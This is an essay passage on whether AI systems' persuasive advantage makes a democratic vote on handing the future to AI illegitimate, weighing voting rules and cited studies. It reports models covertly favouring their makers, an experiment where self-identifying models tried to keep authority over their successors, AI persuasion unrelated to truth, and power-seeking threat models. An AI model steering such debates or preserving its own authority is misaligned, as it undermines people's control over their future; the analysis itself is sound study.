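Waiting reduces the AI's influence only if the AI stops arguing its case in the meantime. Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points and that half of any effect fades within a month. With one conversation a month, the effect would settle at 20 points just after each conversation and 10 points just before the next, however long the assembly waited. Delay would therefore do little to reduce the AI's influence on a member who discussed succession with her own assistant every day. It would also weaken the influence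 of good human speakers and, if succession would be good, postpone the benefits.

Another rule would require several votes, held years apart, all of which must approve succession. The lopsided assembly in the earlier example approved a good succession 95% of the time and a bad one 55% of the time. If it needed three approvals in a row and the votes were otherwise independent, the figures would be

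0.95³ ≈ 0.86 and 0.55³ ≈ 0.17.

The assembly would make the irreversible mistake much less often, but it would reject a good succession 14% of the time instead of 5%. If the same AI advised the same members before each vote, the results would tend to match and the extra votes would add little. New members and long gaps between votes would help. This case for repeated votes rests on arithmetic, since researchers have not tested repeated votes against a persuasive AI.

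The rule must also set how soon supporters may try again after a defeat. If they could restart the process immediately, a bad succession with a 17% chance of passing each time would have an 84% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A long wait after each rejection would limit the number of attempts, but would also delay a good proposal that had failed by bad luck.

### Who stays away

All of these rules leave AI some role in the process, which could affect who takes part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, told 1,850 people in Germany about tasks such as fact-checking and summarising arguments, randomly presenting each task as done by a human or an AI. People were less interested in joining a deliberation when an AI did the task, and they expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. The survey measured stated interest, so it doesn't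 show how many people would actually decline to take part.

This "AI penalty" was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and larger among people who saw more risks. On most topics, this might only reduce attendance. On succession, it could change the result, because attitudes to AI are closely related to views on the question. Suppose organisers invite 600 opponents of succession and 400 supporters to an AI-run assembly. If 10% of the opponents and 20% of the supporters accept, the assembly will have 60 opponents and 80 supporters. It will be 57% in favour of succession, even though 60% of the population is against it.

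Organisers could reserve seats for people who are wary of AI, as they already do for different ages and regions, but those who accept may be the least wary of that group. Tessler and colleagues worry that distrust of an AI mediator can undermine a deliberation's legitimacy, and they suggest explaining clearly how the system works. That is a good idea for most topics. On succession, though, members ought to discount what they hear from an AI, and some of their distrust does that. An organiser who talked them out of it might fill more seats with people who are easier to persuade.

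## Does the asymmetry make a decision on succession unfair?

Suppose an assembly adopts the best of these rules, finds seats for people who are wary of AI, and votes for AI succession anyway. The losing side might still say that the decision doesn't bind them, because AI systems had too much influence over the winners. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems can move deliberators more than humans can.
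2. This advantage does not depend on being right.
3. On succession, the advantage may fall on one side.
4. Deliberators cannot reliably correct for it.
5. A decision shaped by such an advantage lacks authority, above all when nobody can undo it.

They conclude that the vote has no authority over them, so they have no obligation to obey it. The first four premises are mainly factual, while the fifth is a moral claim. No experiment has tested any of these premises on succession itself, so applying the existing evidence to succession requires inference.

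### From policy to survival

The claim that AI systems can sway deliberators more than humans can is the best supported. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI in their contests was more persuasive than the humans on all ten policy positions, and they estimated that a new human persuader from any of their groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating it.

But a fifteen-minute chat about UK policy is very different from deciding whether humanity should stay in charge. Someone can change her mind about a tax without changing how she sees herself, but succession bears on her children, her religion and whether human history has a point, and she may be much less willing to change her views on those. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's persuasiveness may differ where the stakes are higher, as in choosing a candidate. GPT-4o raised people's concern for digital humans in one experiment,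 but no human persuader took part, so the result doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than humans on questions about AI.

Studying the question beforehand might shrink the AI's lead over a human persuader a little. But the lead was more than twice as large among listeners who started out fairly hostile to the position as among fairly friendly ones, perhaps partly because friendly listeners had less room to move toward it. If most people initially oppose succession, an AI arguing for it would mostly be talking to the listeners with whom its lead is largest.

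Any vote on succession would also involve later systems than those researchers have tested. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to do something that isn't in the child's interest. The comparison shows how wide the gap could become, but it isn't evidence that it will become that wide. Today's gap is of a different kind, because the AI lost its lead over expert debaters when it had to write at their speed and length, whereas an adult speaking slowly can still talk a child into most things. The first premise therefore has strong support for text conversations about policy but only moderate support for succession.

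### What being right could mean

The second premise, that the advantage doesn't depend on being right, is well supported for factual claims. In the same experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and equally associated with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

One reply is that the better-informed advocate deserves to win, and that AI may leave people knowing more than they did. Hackenburg and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and think we should compare AI persuasion with whatever it replaces, since much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading. Suppose an AI makes 36 claims, 30 of them true, and the campaigner it replaces would have made nine, eight of them true. A listener who believes everything she hears gets 22 more truths and five more falsehoods from the AI. She would probably do better in a quiz on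 the subject. But if one of the AI's falsehoods is that humans could reverse any handover within ten years, she may be in a worse position to vote on succession than if she had heard only the campaigner.

The reply shows that the asymmetry can do good, but an advocate who informs people can win them over to a bad conclusion as easily as to a good one. The reply also assumes that we know what a good conclusion is. Succession is largely a question of value, and philosophers disagree about what it means to be right about such questions.

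In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous author who was then a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that a sufficiently able AI might find moral truths, if there are any. The essay proposes that humanity hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about morality and change their priorities when the arguments require it. To learn whether such a system had found a truth and not just a view it liked, we would ask it, once we had some assurance that it was good at philosophy. We could get that assurance by surveying professional philosophers or building benchmarks.

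But philosophers would judge the AI's ability largely by how good its arguments seemed to them, the same way Gorgias's assembly would have chosen its physician. A highly persuasive AI that was mediocre at philosophy might therefore do very well in the survey. Benchmarks avoid this problem, but they need questions with agreed answers, and people don't agree on whether humanity should hand over its future.

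On another account, being right about a question of value means holding the view you would reach after enough reflection. Neuman describes a method of this sort from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Neuman thinks language models could help by pointing out where someone's judgements conflict.

Imagine a deliberator who believes that welfare counts equally no matter who has it, and also that humanity shouldn't die out to make room for happier beings. An AI shows her that these beliefs conflict. She can resolve the conflict by giving up either one. An advocate of succession would argue against the second belief and an opponent would argue against the first, and each could truthfully say that it had helped her think more clearly. Which belief she drops may depend on which of them is more persuasive.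 Nobody has shown that more persuasive advocates tend to lead people to the views they would still hold after a lifetime of thought.

There may also be no right answer beyond what people want. In that case, neither side could be wrong about the conclusion, so the persuasive advantage would not depend on being right. The asymmetry would still matter, because the decision might reflect the wishes of whoever directed the AI instead of those of the people bound by it.

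### Whoever gives the instructions

Models argue for the side they are assigned, as they did in the persuasion experiments. A critic of the third premise can therefore say that the persuasive advantage belongs to whoever builds or instructs the AI, and does not inherently favor either side of a debate about succession.

The critic seems right about where much of the power lies, but this doesn't make the advantage balanced. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. It could go to the companies, campaigns and governments that can afford the best systems. Or, if everyone can use those systems, it could go to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will and won't argue for. They also think cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. An expert advocate that costs almost nothing would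 greatly help ten volunteers opposing succession, provided that its supplier lets it take their side.

AI companies supply the systems that could sway a decision on succession, and they have an unusually direct interest in how much power AI systems get. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, quote OpenAI's published rules, which forbid the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, even by selective emphasis, and Anthropic's statement that its model should not privilege the company's interests when it helps people. They nevertheless found that some AI systems selectively play down controversies about their creators. This is a much smaller matter than tilting a debate on succession, but it shows that a model can favour its maker without any user asking it to.

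A model might also come to favour itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models decided who would control a successor model. Ordinary versions gave control to the human operator 96% of the time. The researchers also trained versions to identify with things such as their own weights, their model family or their goals. Some of these versions tried to make the successor a continuation of themselves, and in the most extreme group 17% of choices would have kept the model in authority after its retirement. This suggests that training can give a model an interest in succession that it didn't start with. The experiment didn't test whether such a model would try to persuade humans.

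The direction of any lean is harder to establish. Trabelsi and colleagues found that models exaggerated the pay of AI jobs, which is weak evidence of a lean towards AI. But *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers about the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and almost all named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. The researchers warn that these aren't independent judgements, because they probably reflect published expert polls and companies' training choices. A deliberator who asked several models for a second opinion might therefore get the same reason for caution each time and mistake it for a consensus. Bo and colleagues also found that a model's lean could reverse depending on how they asked about it.

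There is decent evidence that models share leanings, but little about which way they would lean on succession. The premise is only that the advantage *may* fall on one side, which is easy to accept. The stronger claim that AI systems would push people towards succession doesn't have enough support.

Not knowing the direction matters a great deal for one kind of complaint and hardly at all for another. Take the assembly from earlier, in which a strong advocate's side wins 95% of the time when it is right and 55% of the time when it is wrong. If the advocate is as likely to lean one way as the other, the assembly is right as often as it would be without it, so nobody could complain that its decisions had become less reliable. But if succession is as likely to be good as bad, the advocate's side now wins

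0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.75

of the time, instead of half. Whoever settles which way the AI leans, whether deliberately or through careless training, has gained a lot of control over the result.

### Correcting too little or too much

The fourth premise is that deliberators can't reliably correct for the AI's persuasive advantage. It has moderate support, which is stronger for individuals than for institutions. Labeling messages as AI-written hardly changed how much they persuaded people. Limiting how much an AI writes works better, but such limits don't cover the assistants that members consult at home.

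Bentham's Bulldog has the opposite worry, that people won't listen enough. If AI systems discovered that a widely held moral belief was false and said so, Bentham's Bulldog expects that most people would ignore them, much as they ignore expert testimony on non-empirical questions. This could well be true even though AI systems are so persuasive about policy, since someone may accept an AI's figures on housing but dismiss its moral views.

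This doesn't show that deliberators can correct for the asymmetry. Someone who gives an AI's good arguments no weight is also making a mistake. If people are too trusting of AI about facts and too dismissive of it about morality, they would make both errors in a debate on succession, and we have no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

Organisers could do more to make this premise false than any of the other four. Better rules would help, as would better evidence about how often a given model misleads people, but an assembly cannot make its members write as fast as an AI.

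### What politics tolerates

Eloquence has always been an advantage in human politics, and few people think a charismatic candidate's victory is void. If a gifted speaker's influence doesn't invalidate an election, it isn't obvious why an AI's influence should invalidate a vote on succession.

Part of the answer is that voters get another turn. Suppose a parliament has adopted a bad policy and votes on it again every five years. With evenly matched speakers, it keeps the policy 30% of the time at each vote. The policy will last, on average,

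5 ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 7 years.

With a much stronger advocate on the wrong side, parliament keeps it 55% of the time, and it lasts

5 ÷ (1 − 0.55) ≈ 11 years.

Unequal eloquence has cost the country about four years of bad policy. That is a real cost, but people can live with it, and they may prefer it to restricting who can speak. If the first vote can't be undone, there is no second vote to stop the mistake, and the extra cost has no limit. (The example treats the votes as independent, so it flatters parliament if the same advocate keeps using the same arguments.)

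Irreversibility can't be the whole answer, though. Governments flood valleys to build reservoirs and go to war on ordinary majorities, and the losers mostly accept that the decision was legitimate. People tend to ask for a higher standard when a choice is hard to reverse, such as the supermajorities that many countries require to amend their constitutions. Succession would be harder to reverse than any of these and would bind far more people, most of them not yet born. It seems reasonable to set a higher standard for succession than for a reservoir, but that is a weaker claim than saying the decision would have no authority.

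We don't hold a child to an agreement that a clever adult talked her into, so if AI systems become to us as adults are to children, our agreement to succession shouldn't count for much either. But Bentham's Bulldog uses the comparison with children to make the opposite point. We don't let children vote, and few people object, because what matters is that someone makes good decisions on their behalf. If humans were like children beside AI systems, our agreement might be both worthless and unnecessary. But succession differs from guardianship in ways that favour caution. Parents give up their authority when the child grows up, while a succession would have no such end date. A child also doesn't choose her guardians on the advice of the candidates, as we might if we decided on succession with advice from AI systems.

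### Consent and understanding

A vote for succession would be an act of consent, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that political legitimacy depends on consent being informed. The paper is about a different use of AI, in which a system infers what people collectively want from their written opinions. It argues that nobody can follow how such a system weighs the opinions, and that people can't commit themselves to something they don't understand. The paper also quotes Pettit's view that a democratic state needs a system of control "in which individuals equally share".

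Both points apply to succession, although only the one about equal control has much to do with persuasion. If one advocate, or the company behind it, changes far more votes than anyone else, people no longer share control equally, even though each has one vote. Understanding would be a problem even if no AI took part in the debate. Humans who agreed to hand over the future would need some idea of what their successors would value and whether they would be conscious, and at present they would lack it. This gap gives the losing side in the assembly a second reason to doubt the decision, which would remain if all the speakers were equally persuasive. A truthful AI might improve people's understanding.

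In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out a six-premise argument that AI systems with bad objectives could permanently disempower humanity. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to keep power over AI systems. He writes that sharing power with them may be the right path in the end, but that it should be one we chose "on purpose, with full knowledge of what we were doing and why". He fears that we will lose control before we are mature enough to choose wisely. About the moral standing of AI systems, he says that "we know not what we do".

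Carlsmith contrasts choosing a path with having AI systems force it on us. Succession by persuasion falls somewhere between the two, because voters would act on purpose and without being forced, but might not understand well why they were doing it. He also lists manipulating moral and political debate among the ways a misaligned system could gain power, so he presumably would not count every vote as the kind of choice he wants.

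*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes setting our own goals as a kind of control that humanity could lose, and suggests that an ideology in favour of giving it up to AI may soon gain ground. Its extreme example is Way of the Future, a religion founded in 2015 around the worship of an AI godhead. It also notes that many societies believed their goals came from a divine order, so people have often been content to see their purposes as set from outside. A society could gladly let AI set its goals, which would make the loss harder to recognise.

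### Does it matter who decides?

The most serious challenge to the fifth premise is that a decision's authority may depend on how good it is and hardly at all on how people reached it. Bentham's Bulldog holds that democratic participation is plausibly valuable only as a means, because votes tend to lead to good results. We already let elected representatives decide for us, and we don't ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments to develop.

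The essay then considers how many minds the decision would affect. Nearly all future minds may be digital, and a human-run future might neglect or mistreat them, as humans have often done to those unlike themselves. If AI systems would look after them better, a handoff might benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a say. Even someone who values participation for its own sake might think the handoff justified.

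Even if all of this is true, we would still need to find out whether the available AI systems would make better decisions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and gives six conditions to meet first. The systems should be aligned, good at philosophy, willing to keep changing their values, consistent in their preferences, intelligent enough for the decisions involved and tested on lower-stakes decisions. There should also be a period in which humans make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

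Someone has to judge whether a system meets those conditions, and they would consult AI while doing so. The asymmetry could then affect the certification instead of the vote. The essay suggests examining a model's inner workings and watching how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. The asymmetry matters less for these tests because they don't depend on how well the model talks. It matters more for judging philosophical ability, where most of the evidence is arguments.

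The same billions of digital minds could also suffer if the wrong successors took over, and humans could no longer help them. The size of the stakes is a reason to want the right answer, but not to trust a particular assembly's answer. And voters can dismiss their representatives, which they couldn't do after a full handoff. The essay proposes a compromise that would leave humans in control of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens to the rest of the universe. That would keep some of our choices open, although humans would depend on much more powerful AI systems to respect the arrangement.

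Estlund's theory gives even people who care about fair procedures a reason to qualify the fifth premise. He requires a procedure to be better than the alternatives at finding right answers, and the alternative to an imperfect deliberation may be worse. If firms and ministries would otherwise hand power to AI systems gradually without asking anybody, a vote with an overpoweringly persuasive AI advocate might still be an improvement. The premise is best supported when the choice is permanent and waiting is possible. It is weak for choices that people can revisit, such as a five-year trial in which AI systems run one public service.

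### A "no" that AI steered people towards

The argument so far applies equally to a vote against succession. Loss of control is the danger that appears in almost every model's answers, and a company could easily decide that its models must never argue for succession. Only opponents of succession would then have an expert advocate.

If the strong advocate in the assembly always opposed succession, the assembly would reject a bad succession 95% of the time and a good one 55% of the time. Its "no" would provide exactly as little evidence as the "yes" of an assembly whose strong advocate always supported succession. Someone who would challenge the "yes" because of the AI's influence should also challenge the "no", even if she is relieved by it.

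Unlike a "yes", a "no" leaves humans with the power to ask again, so they can correct a mistake. But if the same models advise each new generation, the same lean will be there at every vote, and the mistake may persist. The delay could also do harm that a later "yes" wouldn't undo. If Bentham's Bulldog is right about digital minds, humans could mistreat enormous numbers of them during a century of mistaken refusals.

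Some refusals are also permanent. A treaty that kept humans in control for ever and could not be amended would close off as many options as a handover, and would need as much authority. A fifty-year refusal would need much less, but still some, since it would have to bind people who want to go ahead.

### Arguments that nobody hears

An assembly might conclude that it should refuse to listen to the stronger arguer, and in some cases this has philosophical support. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Jeremy Fantl defends a form of dogmatism on which someone who knows a thing may be closed-minded towards arguments against it. A deliberator who knows that it would be wrong to kill living people to make room for AI systems needn't reconsider because a model has produced a brilliant case for doing so, even if she can't find the flaw. But hardly anyone can claim to know whether a voluntary succession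 in some distant century would be good, so Fantl's defence would rarely apply to that question.

An assembly that refuses to listen to AI may miss arguments that are true. Bentham's Bulldog points out that nearly all past societies made terrible moral mistakes and that it would be very suspicious if ours were the first not to. The essay's example is the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about. An AI might be the first to raise a consideration like this about succession, on either side, and an assembly that had excluded AI would not hear it.

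An assembly may be able to consider an AI's argument while reducing the AI's persuasive advantage. Suppose the AI submits a new argument in writing, and a few members restate it in their own words and defend it to the others without the AI's help. If the argument still convinces people at human speed and length, the volume of the AI's writing probably isn't what convinced them. Researchers haven't tried this, and it would exclude any true arguments that are too long or difficult for a human to restate. Those are the arguments for which we would need AI most.

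### Suspicion, insufficient consent, or a bar

The losing side concludes that the vote has no authority, but they could draw other conclusions. The most modest is that people should treat the result as weaker evidence than an ordinary vote and look for ways to check it. This follows from the four factual premises, without any claim about authority, as long as there is some reason to think the AI leaned towards the side that won.

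Suspicion of a vote for succession need not mean discounting it much. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that succession would be good should raise her estimate to 37% if an evenly matched assembly votes for it. If an AI advocate that always supports succession took part, the vote is weaker evidence, but she should still raise her estimate to 30%.

A stronger conclusion is that consent reached under such an advantage isn't enough to authorise an irreversible succession, however large the majority. Medicine has a similar rule. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement before an operation, but that agreement doesn't justify an unnecessary one. If the surgeon is very persuasive and stands to gain, a good hospital will also want a second opinion and time for the patient to think. For succession, the additional requirements might include evidence about the successors that doesn't depend on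 their own testimony, approval by several assemblies years apart, and stages that humans could reverse.

The premises support this second conclusion reasonably well, but only for steps that can't be reversed, where the fifth premise is strongest, and only if we accept the moral judgement that permanent choices require more than a majority. Someone who cares only about results can reach nearly the same position, because extra checks make a persuasive AI less likely to lead people into a permanent mistake. The conclusion doesn't depend on AI systems leaning towards succession, since a permanent refusal would need the same checks. People's satisfaction afterwards couldn't replace those checks. The tool that Fulay and colleagues built made people more accepting of decisions they disagreed with, and humans who had AI advisers with them every day after a handover might well say they were content.

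The premises don't support the strongest conclusion, that humanity must not decide on succession at all while AI systems are more persuasive. Deliberators don't reliably correct for the asymmetry, but rules might still do so, and limits on speed and length have already removed the AI's lead over experts in one setting. A bar on deciding would also leave the gradual handover free to continue, since it can happen without a decision.

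The asymmetry may never end, because coaching is unlikely ever to make humans write as fast as machines. A bar on deciding about succession that lasted as long as the asymmetry could therefore become a permanent "no" that nobody had voted for. People would also have to adopt the bar in a debate where the same AI systems were advising everyone. If the systems' influence makes a decision on succession illegitimate, it would be hard to explain why it doesn't make the decision to adopt the bar illegitimate too.
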